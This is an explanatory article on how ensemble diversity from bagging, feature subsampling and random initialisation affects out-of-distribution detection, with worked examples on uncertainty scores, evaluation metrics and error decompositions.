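# Ensemble diversity for out-of-distribution detection: bagging, feature subsampling and dropout compared

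## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how does an ensemble flag one?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. A model's accuracy on a new case depends on how closely that case resembles the training examples. Given a very different input, many models still return an answer, often with a high probability. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that is trained on pictures of cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The picture is valid but belongs to a different task, so neither available answer fits it. The term dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), and most applications are in areas where a wrong answer can cause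 serious harm, such as driving or medical imaging.

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that perform the same task. Their outputs are combined, usually by averaging, which tends to make predictions more accurate. For OOD detection, an engineer can also compare the members' outputs on a single input. Training data constrain the members more tightly where examples are dense than elsewhere, so a wide spread of outputs may mark an unfamiliar input, though how reliably it does so is in dispute. Neither averaging nor comparison helps if the members all make the same mistake.

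### A fault detector and a mild fault

Suppose an engineer wants to detect faults in a large cooling machine from its sensor readings. Finely graded fault data take a lot of effort to collect, so the engineer has readings only from the healthy machine and from severe faults. A classifier trained on these readings outputs a probability of fault between 0 and 1, and it separates the two groups almost perfectly. If the machine then develops a mild fault, its readings come from a condition that was not in the training data. *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation using faults at four levels of severity. Its experiments train classifiers on normal readings and level-four faults, then test them on levels one to three.

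Any boundary through the gap between the two training groups separates the training data equally well. The members of an ensemble place their boundaries differently, so a moderate fault can fall on the "fault" side of some and the "normal" side of others, and this disagreement flags it. The mildest faults are so close to the healthy readings that they may fall on the "normal" side of every boundary, in which case the members agree on the wrong answer.

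An anomaly is a rare or abnormal case that a detector is meant to flag. An OOD input comes from outside the training distribution. A severe fault is an anomaly but not OOD here, since the engineer trained on severe faults; a mild fault is both. Readings from a healthy machine running under new conditions are OOD but not anomalies, and Jin and colleagues also put such readings into their test data. A detector that flags one of them has found an OOD input, but it has also raised a false alarm because the machine is healthy.

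*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some authors use "anomaly", "outlier", "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, while others distinguish between them. Yang and colleagues sort the cases by what has changed. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, like the bird among cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Most OOD research concerns semantic shift. A mild fault is hard to place in this scheme, because the label "fault" was in the training data and only the readings are new.

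Whatever the definition, a detector assigns each input a single score that should be higher for more suspicious inputs. It flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Three experimental settings

The evidence on ensemble diversity comes from three kinds of experiment, and a result from one need not carry over to another.

**Classifiers trained on normal and severe cases.** The cooling machine is an example. Its OOD inputs are related to some of the training data, and Jin and colleagues suspect that the labelled severe faults already contain part of the information needed to detect these inputs.

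In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, then tested them on images from outside those classes. Some showed closely related classes, while others were frames of colonoscopy video or random noise. Such classifiers have no "anomaly" output, so the out-of-distribution score has to come from something like how they spread probability across the classes they know.

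A detector trained without anomaly labels usually learns from normal data alone. A common choice is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are rebuilt less accurately, though *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some OOD inputs quite well. In a variant that Yang and colleagues call outlier detection, there is no separate training set. The detector receives unlabelled data that includes anomalies and treats the majority as normal.

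Without class probabilities, the engineer cannot compute the entropy-based scores described below, and has to put the models' scores on a common scale before averaging them. If one autoencoder's errors run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the unscaled average depends almost entirely on the second.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector might give four readings from a healthy machine scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four readings from mild faults scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches every fault but also flags one healthy reading, so its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses two of the four faults. The better threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed fault.

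Jin and colleagues set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false positive rate in advance, a method they take from radar. To allow 1%, the engineer finds the score that only 1% of the normal training readings exceed and uses it as the threshold. The procedure needs no examples of mild faults, but the rate stays at 1% only while new normal readings resemble the training readings.

Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on a threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The eight readings make 16 pairs of one fault and one healthy reading, and the fault scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A detector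 no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) cautions that it can look too good when they are rare. For example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate that monitors 10,000 healthy readings and 10 faults raises about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

FPR@95 fixes one operating point instead, and two incompatible versions of it are in use. Suppose a detector is tested on 20 normal readings and 20 mild faults. When the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 19 of the normal readings, it also accepts 6 of the faults. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal, which here is 30%. When the threshold is lowered until the detector catches 19 of the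 faults, it also flags 10 normal readings. In *MorphSNN* (2026), FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs flagged, which is 50% for the same detector and readings. The 2017 version counts accepted faults as "false positives", although an engineer would call them missed detections. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use.

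In the same paper, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Although ODIN's AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 89.9%, it missed 50.9% of them when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of the images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. Benchmarks commonly let the threshold vary with each OOD dataset, but an engineer who deploys a detector has to choose one threshold without knowing what inputs will arrive. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the threshold on normal data, or on a separate set of OOD data not used in the final test.

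### Turning several outputs into one score

In the fault example, each member outputs a probability for "normal" and one for "fault", which add up to 1. The simplest ensemble score is the mean output, the average of the members' fault probabilities.

Another is the entropy of the mean. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c.

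With two classes, the entropy of the ensemble's mean output ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit at an even split. A severe fault with a mean fault probability of 0.99 gets nearly the highest possible mean score, but its entropy is only 0.08 bits. The mean can therefore be used to find inputs that look faulty, and the entropy to find those on which the ensemble is undecided. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) use both in *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, so that a human reviewer receives every case the ensemble classifies as a fault, plus the most uncertain of those it classifies as normal.

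Both scores depend only on the average, which can hide disagreement among the members. The variance of the members' fault probabilities measures that disagreement directly. But variance can miss uncertainty that the members share, as Jin and colleagues point out in this second paper. If every member outputs 0.5, the variance is zero, even though the prediction is about as uncertain as it can be.

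Mutual information connects the two views. It is the entropy of the mean minus the average of the members' own entropies, and rearranging that definition gives an identity:

entropy of the mean = average entropy of the members + mutual information

or, in words, total uncertainty = average uncertainty + disagreement. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. For an ensemble, that means knowing which member to trust.

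The result of the subtraction, the mutual information, measures disagreement because it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's output p to the mean output q. This divergence, Σ p(c) log₂ [p(c)/q(c)], measures how far p departs from q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so mutual information is zero exactly when all members give the same output. The equality follows from splitting the logarithm into log₂ p(c) − log₂ q(c) and averaging over the members. The log₂ p(c) term becomes minus the average entropy, and the −log₂ q(c) term becomes the entropy of the mean, because the members' p average to q.

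A two-member ensemble illustrates the identity. If one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 1 bit, but so is each member's own entropy, and the mutual information is 0. The table adds two more cases, with entropies in bits.

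| Fault probabilities of the two members | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Total entropy alone does not distinguish the top three rows. The members in the 0.4 and 0.6 pair favour opposite classes, just as those in the 0.1 and 0.9 pair do, yet their mutual information is close to zero. Total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes, so when the members' own entropies are already high, their mutual information must be small.

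The same split exists for models that predict a number instead of a class, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose two members predict sensor values of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1, the variance of the two predictions around their mean, which measures disagreement, is 4, and the total is 5. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, built a fault-diagnosis system on this version. When disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input as out of range and gives no diagnosis. They illustrate the idea with ten networks trained on a noisy cubic curve with inputs between −2 and 2, which disagree once the inputs go beyond that range. Xia and Bouganis object that researchers tend to demonstrate the intuition on one-dimensional toy data like this.

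Many papers go further and interpret average uncertainty as "aleatoric", meaning noise that more data would not remove, and disagreement as "epistemic", meaning ignorance that more data could remove. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) sets out this interpretation for both entropy and variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale et al., 2022) accepts the arithmetic but disputes the interpretation. If the fault probabilities from a very large ensemble are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common picture of complete ignorance, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. If half the members give exactly 0 and half give exactly 1, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit, so the measure does not peak where ignorance is supposed to be greatest. *Uncertainty quantification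 for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise or as ignorance depending on the model and the features. For flagging OOD inputs, the names "average uncertainty" and "disagreement" are enough, because they describe what the engineer computes without assuming a cause.

### Where the members' differences come from

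Models trained on the same data by the same deterministic procedure are identical and never disagree, so an ensemble needs some source of variation among its members. In sample bagging, each member trains on its own random sample of the training examples. In feature bagging, also called feature subsampling or the random subspace method, each member receives only a random subset of the input features, such as 14 of a machine's 16 sensor measurements. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times on the same input, with different units switched off at random each time, and treats the runs as members. A deep ensemble, the usual standard of comparison for neural networks, consists of networks trained separately on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples.

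## Why should it help that the members differ?

Differences between members can help a detector in two ways. Averaging the members' outputs cancels part of their errors, as long as those errors differ. The members' disagreement can also serve as an OOD score, but only if they disagree more on OOD inputs than on normal ones. If they disagree equally on both, the variance of their outputs has an AUROC of 0.5, however diverse the ensemble is.

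### Averaging and the correlation between members

Take one reading from the cooling machine, and suppose that each member's score for it is off by a random error with variance σ². The error is random in the sense that a new training sample or a new random start would have produced a different one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. M members have M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by M²:

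variance of the average = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the last term shrinks as members are added, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ². With σ² = 1, the average of ten members has a variance of 0.91 if ρ = 0.9 and 0.37 if ρ = 0.3. Adding another 90 members lowers these figures only to 0.901 and 0.307. The average of two members with a correlation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.65, which is lower than that of a million members with a correlation of 0.9.

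The effect on detection can be large. Suppose mild faults score 1.5 higher than normal readings on average, and the errors are normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next. A single member with an error variance of 1 then has an AUROC of 0.86. Averaging ten members raises it to 0.87 if ρ = 0.9 and to 0.96 if ρ = 0.3.

The chapter *Random Forests* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* applies the formula to random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that consider only a random selection of features at each split. Here ρ is the correlation between two trees' predictions for a single input over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new training data, and it can differ from one input to the next. The chapter warns that ρ is commonly misread as the correlation between two finished trees across a dataset. For any fixed training set,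 the trees are independent random draws, so their covariance at a given input is zero. The correlation arises because all the trees in a repetition depend on the same training data.

O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives two reasons why adding trees cannot reduce a forest's variance below a certain level. Different trees reuse the same observations, and independently grown trees still tend to divide the input space in similar ways. This similarity persists even if no two trees share an observation, so giving each member its own data does not make the members independent.

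An ensemble whose members share errors can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, though weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain part of it.

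### The error of an ensemble on one input

The correlation formula describes what happens over many possible training runs. For an ensemble that already exists, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds on every single input. If the correct output is y, the members' outputs are qᵢ and their mean is q̄, then

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

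or, in words, ensemble squared error = average member error − spread around the mean. To prove it, write each member's error as its deviation from the mean plus the ensemble's error: qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y). Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

Suppose three members assign fault scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to an anomaly whose correct score is 1. Their mean score is 0.5, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.25. The members' own squared errors are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.297, and the variance of their scores is 0.047. Subtracting the variance from the average error gives the ensemble's error, 0.297 − 0.047 = 0.25, as the identity requires.

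Since the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, which here has an error of 0.09. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent result for classifiers, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

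### The cost of making members differ

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to many other measures of error and to averages over possible training sets. Its general form is

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. Bias is how far a member's typical prediction, over many training sets, is from the best possible prediction. Variance is how much a member's prediction changes from one training set to another, and diversity is the expected spread among the members' predictions.

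The result requires combining the members' outputs in a way that matches the error measure. This means using the ordinary mean for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. With an ordinary mean of the probabilities, the ensemble's cross-entropy is still no worse than the average of its members', but the size of the gain depends on the true label.

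A majority vote can do worse than the average member. Suppose there are three faults, and each of three members detects a different one. The average member detects a third of the faults, but the majority vote detects none.

Diversity has a minus sign in the equation, which makes it tempting to maximise it. Wood and colleagues caution that more diversity reduces the error only if bias and variance stay fixed. The correlation formula shows why. When the members all have the same bias, diversity under squared error equals their average variance minus the variance of the ensemble:

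diversity = (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)σ²

Lowering ρ increases diversity and makes the ensemble more accurate. Raising σ² also increases diversity, but it makes the ensemble noisier. Under the formula, diversity cannot exceed σ², so members whose outputs barely change with the training data cannot be very diverse.

A simple example from *Random Forests* shows that averaging members that differ may be no better than using the ordinary mean. The example replaces the mean of N numbers with the average of many resampled means, each computed from N random draws with replacement from those numbers. Two resampled means have a correlation of about 0.5, but each has about twice the variance of the ordinary mean. The variance of their average therefore cannot fall below 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the variance of the ordinary mean, however many are averaged.

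Restricting each member's data can also raise its bias. In the earlier example, the anomaly had scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. If the engineer withholds some sensors from each member, and the first member loses the one that responds most to this fault, the scores might become 0, 0.5 and 0.7. The spread nearly doubles, from 0.047 to 0.087, but the average member error rises from 0.297 to 0.447. The ensemble's error therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.447 − 0.087 = 0.36.

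*When do Random Forests work?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for trees. Limiting the splits each tree can consider lowers the correlation between trees but may increase each tree's bias. A forest has the same bias as its individual trees, so averaging does not remove the increase.

Greater diversity lowers an ensemble's error only if it outweighs any increase in the members' bias and variance. Wood and colleagues compared random forests with ensembles of trees that used only sample bagging, on images of handwritten digits. The random forests' trees had higher variance, and small forests did worse than small ensembles of bagged trees. As the ensembles grew, the forests' greater diversity outweighed the extra variance, and the forests did better. In another test on the digits, networks with 20 hidden units formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger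 networks did better because its members had lower bias and variance.

Krogh and Vedelsby also found no general rule for whether training the members on different examples reduces the ensemble's error. They trained five small networks on 200 examples, withholding a different set from each network. Withholding 40 examples per network left the ensemble's error about the same as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples could raise or lower the error.

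The clearest evidence that making members differ can hurt an ensemble comes from large image classifiers. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that rewarded members for making different predictions. This improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, the strongest reward they report lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

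Their explanation is that large networks are usually both correct and confident. When every member already gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the members can differ substantially only if some become less confident in that class. The reward cannot apply only to mistakes, because that would require knowing in advance where the mistakes will be. These experiments measured how well the ensembles classified images, not how well they detected OOD inputs. A detector that relies on disagreement might benefit from differences that make classification worse.

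### Disagreement beyond the training data

The Krogh and Vedelsby identity also gives a reason to treat disagreement as a warning. An ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread of their predictions. A large spread therefore means that the average error is large, and an engineer can compute the spread without knowing the correct answer. The error may still be large when the spread is small, because the members may share a mistake.

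Krogh and Vedelsby add that networks which closely fit the same training examples must agree at those examples, so a large spread is unlikely very near a training example. They illustrated this with five networks that learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. The spread followed the error closely, though not perfectly. In another experiment, they repeatedly picked the point on which the members disagreed most from 800 random candidates and added it to the training set. The resulting ensembles were more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen points.

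For the fault detector, Jin and colleagues draw the members' decision boundaries as lines that fan out across the gap between normal readings and severe faults. A one-dimensional example shows which readings disagreement can flag. In this example, normal readings lie between 0 and 1 and severe faults between 4 and 5. Five members separate the two groups perfectly, with boundaries at 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.2. Each member outputs 1 for a reading above its boundary and 0 for one below it.

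| Reading | Members that output "fault" | Mean output | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (very mild fault) | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 (mild fault) | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 3.0 (moderate fault) | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 (far beyond the severe faults) | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

Disagreement flags the readings at 2.0 and 3.0 but misses the very mild fault at 1.2. Adding members helps only if some of their boundaries fall between 1 and 1.2, and a training method that tends to place boundaries mid-gap will rarely put one there. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the boundaries towards the normal cluster instead. If all five move down by 0.3, the lowest is at 1.1 and one member now flags the very mild fault. This also raises the risk of false alarms, because a healthy reading only slightly above the usual range can now cross that boundary.

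The reading at 10 shows a different weakness, because the members agree completely on it even though it is further from the training data than any reading in the gap. The mean output still flags it as a fault, but the variance does not mark it as unfamiliar. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, point out that an ensemble's disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing the new input with the training inputs. They study networks that replace slow engineering simulations, and conclude that engineers have to test whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

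Members therefore tend to disagree more away from the training data, but whether they do depends on the members and the input. *OOD-RL-Bench* relies on this tendency for models that predict the result of an agent's action. Abe and colleagues (2022) treat it as a hypothesis, and their tests on image networks cast doubt on how much information disagreement adds beyond the members' own uncertainty.

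### Shared blind spots

An engineer can use labelled validation data to check how often two members make the same mistakes, but if those data resemble the training data, the check does not show how the members will behave on OOD inputs. Suppose each member of a fault detector uses a different sensor, and the noise in each sensor is unrelated to the noise in the others. The members' errors on normal readings may then be almost uncorrelated. If a new fault affects a part of the machine that none of the sensors covers, every member will still miss it. Retraining would not change the result, so the error is bias, which averaging does not reduce and the variance of the outputs does not reveal.

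Networks can all ignore the same features even when every network receives them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examined ensembles of independently trained networks on artificial data. When several features were equally simple and predictive, different random starts led the networks to rely on different features, and combining the networks improved performance. In another dataset, where one feature was simpler but noisier than the others, every network relied on that feature alone and learned essentially the same decision boundary.

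Such shortcuts can also increase disagreement. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then tested them on images of zeros. When at least 95% of the training images had a colour that gave away the group, the members made confident, conflicting predictions for most zeros, and mutual information was close to its maximum. Without the colours, only a few zeros produced full disagreement. Zero was new to the networks in both cases, so the difference came from what they had learned to rely on. When the clue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members disagreed at first but began to agree again as training continued.

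Changing the random start or the training sample may do little to prevent this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the correlated-average formula to networks' internal features and argues that less correlated features separate normal and OOD inputs better. The paper also reports how closely two networks' features match after a linear transformation, on an index from 0 to 1. Two networks with different random starts scored 0.853. The features also matched closely, on both normal and OOD images, when the networks had different starts and trained on different 80% samples of the data. A network trained on labels and one trained without them, using SimCLR, scored only about 0.09. Two networks with matching features can still give different outputs, but the match suggests that both respond to the same aspects of an image.

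*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that networks' errors coincided less as their training methods differed more. Networks that differed only in their random start shared the most errors. Better members may also share more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by itself.

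Ordinary training contains no term that rewards members for differing. One response is to train them to disagree, as in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which uses several output layers of a single network as the members. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred, and the members learn to label clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. The blurred images stand in for OOD inputs, so the method depends on the disagreement carrying over to inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways.

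## What happens when each member learns from a different sample of the data?

Sample bagging, which trains each member on its own random sample of the examples, greatly improves decision trees. Neural networks already differ because of their random initial weights, and bagging has usually lowered their accuracy, mainly because each member trains on fewer distinct examples. Most of the experiments measured accuracy, so they provide only partial evidence on whether bagging helps an ensemble detect out-of-distribution inputs.

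### Breiman's procedure

"Bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating". Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, set out the procedure for a training set of N examples:

1. Draw N examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The result is a bootstrap sample, which contains some examples several times and others not at all.
2. Train one member on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps until the ensemble is large enough. Breiman used 50 members to predict classes and 25 to predict numbers.
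4. For a new input, take the class that most members choose, or average their outputs if they predict a number.

A fault detector needs a graded score, so its engineer would use the members' average output or their disagreement instead of a vote.

Breiman tested bagging on classification trees with seven data sets of 214 to 1,800 cases, and it lowered the error rate on all of them. The error fell from 29.1% to 19.3% on simulated waveforms, but only from 25.3% to 23.9% on a diabetes data set, where Breiman suspected the trees were already close to the lowest achievable error. Bagging also helped on larger data sets. With 15,000 training examples of printed letters, the error fell from 12.6% to 6.4%.

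### How many examples do members see and share?

A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N. The N draws are independent, so the whole sample misses it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as N grows, which gives

share of distinct examples in a bootstrap sample = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2%

The approximation is close even for small data sets. For N = 10, the exact figure is 65.1%. Repeats fill the rest of the sample. About 37% of the original examples appear once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times.

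Members draw their samples independently, so any two both receive a given example with probability 0.632² ≈ 0.40. With 1,000 readings from the cooling machine, each member would train on about 632 distinct readings, and any two members would have about 400 in common. In a five-member ensemble, the probability that every member misses a given reading is 0.368⁵ ≈ 0.7%, so few readings go unused.

An engineer can also draw smaller samples without replacement, so no example appears twice in the same sample. If each member receives a fraction a of the data, two members share on average a² of it.

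| Sample for each member | Distinct examples | Examples that two members share |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 63% | 40% |
| 80% without replacement | 80% | 64% |
| 50% without replacement | 50% | 25% |
| 10% without replacement | 10% | 1% |

Smaller samples make the members less alike and save computation, but each member learns from less data. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, found that trees trained on subsamples drawn without replacement were about as accurate as bagged trees and took less computation to train. Detectors trained without anomaly labels also commonly use such subsamples.

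### Why do decision trees gain more than stable learners?

Resampling creates diversity only if it changes the learner's predictions. Breiman calls a learner unstable if a small change in its training data can change its predictions a great deal. He counts decision trees and neural networks as unstable, and nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an input by its closest training examples, as stable.

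A deep tree is unstable because each split commits to one feature and threshold, and that choice affects every split below it. Suppose one sensor separates healthy readings from severe faults perfectly, and a second sensor separates all but one reading. A tree trained on all the data splits on the first sensor. About 37% of bootstrap samples omit the reading that the second sensor gets wrong, and on those samples the two sensors separate the groups equally well. Some trees trained on them may split on the second sensor and give quite different outputs from the other trees for a fault that affects only one of the two sensors.

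Bühlmann and Yu calculated how much averaging reduces the variance of such hard decisions. In their simplest case, a rule outputs 1 if the mean of some measurements lies below a threshold and 0 otherwise. When the threshold equals the true mean, the output is 1 for half of all possible data sets and 0 for the other half, so its variance is 1/4. Bagging replaces this output with the share of bootstrap means that lie below the threshold, which changes gradually with the sample mean instead of jumping between 0 and 1. In large samples, that share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original.

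Bagging brings no such gain for the ordinary mean, as the earlier example of resampled means showed. It also does little for a fitted curve with a kink but no jump, because a small shift in the kink changes the output only slightly.

Bagging can make stable learners less accurate. Breiman explains this by starting with an ideal version of bagging, in which each member trains on a fresh data set from the real source and averaging the members never increases the expected squared error. Real bagging has only one data set and resamples it to imitate fresh ones, which loses some accuracy. Averaging more than makes up for this loss when the learner is unstable, but a stable learner gains almost nothing from averaging and still loses the accuracy.

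Breiman tested bagging on simulated data sets of 60 cases and 30 variables. Linear regressions that selected a few of the variables were unstable, and bagging could improve them substantially when many variables had small effects. Regression on all 30 variables was fairly stable, and bagging made it worse. A bootstrap sample of 60 cases contains only about 38 distinct cases, which is few for fitting 30 coefficients.

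Voting can also make predictions worse, because it strengthens whichever tendency the learner already has, including a wrong one. Suppose that class A is correct for 90% of the inputs with certain readings and class B for the rest. If a learner chooses class A on 60% of possible training sets and class B on the others, a single learner is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A vote among many such learners almost always chooses class A and is right about 90% of the time. If the learner instead chooses class A on only 40% of training sets, a single learner is right 42% of the time and the vote only about 10%.

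Even when a learner is unstable, models trained on different bootstrap samples may agree on the out-of-distribution inputs a detector needs to flag. Suppose the fault detector has a single sensor, with ten healthy readings at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 and ten severe faults at 4.0, 4.1, ..., 4.9. A tree that splits halfway between the groups places its boundary at 2.5. The boundary moves only if a bootstrap sample omits the reading at 1.0 or 4.0, and omitting only the one at 1.0 moves it just to 2.45. More than 99% of bootstrap samples put it between 2.3 and 2.7. Nearly every tree would therefore classify a mild fault at 2.0 as normal, so disagreement between the trees would not flag it. With more training data, the boundary would move even less, because the next reading would lie closer to the omitted one. With several sensors, the trees can differ more, since they may split on different ones.

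### What happens to neural networks?

Networks also get diversity from their random starting weights, so they do not depend on resampling as trees do. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) compared the two sources of diversity on image classifiers. Their "random starts" ensembles trained every member on all the data from different starting weights. Their "bagging" ensembles gave every member the same starting weights but its own bootstrap sample. A third kind varied both. The ensembles had four members on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes) and five on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of test images that each ensemble classified correctly. NiN is Network in Network, a type of image network.

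| Data and network | One network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, NiN | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, NiN | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Random starts gave the best result in every row. On CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy 6.3 percentage points above that of a single network, while bagging raised it only 1.9. On ImageNet, the bagged NiN ensemble did worse than a single NiN network trained on all the data, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that every ensemble improved on its single model.

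The bagging column puts resampling at a disadvantage because the bagged members shared their starting weights. Comparing the "random starts" and "both" columns is fairer, since members had different starting weights in each and only the "both" ensembles resampled the data. Resampling still lowered the score by between 1.8 and 4.8 points.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to missing examples. A bootstrap sample omits some examples and repeats others, so they ran a control on CIFAR-10 to separate the two effects. They trained networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the full training set. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with bootstrap samples, which suggests that the repeats did little harm.

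They also measured the share of images that at least one member classified correctly. This share should have risen if bagging had made members better at classifying images that others got wrong. It stayed at 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 73.6% to 67.8% for NiN on ImageNet. The bagged members were individually less accurate, and they did not differ in ways that made up for it.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, also found that bagging worsened results in their experiments, and they trained every network on all the data. They consider bagging a good source of diversity for learners that have no randomness of their own. A network's training can end at many different solutions, so it gains less from resampling, but it still loses 37% of its examples.

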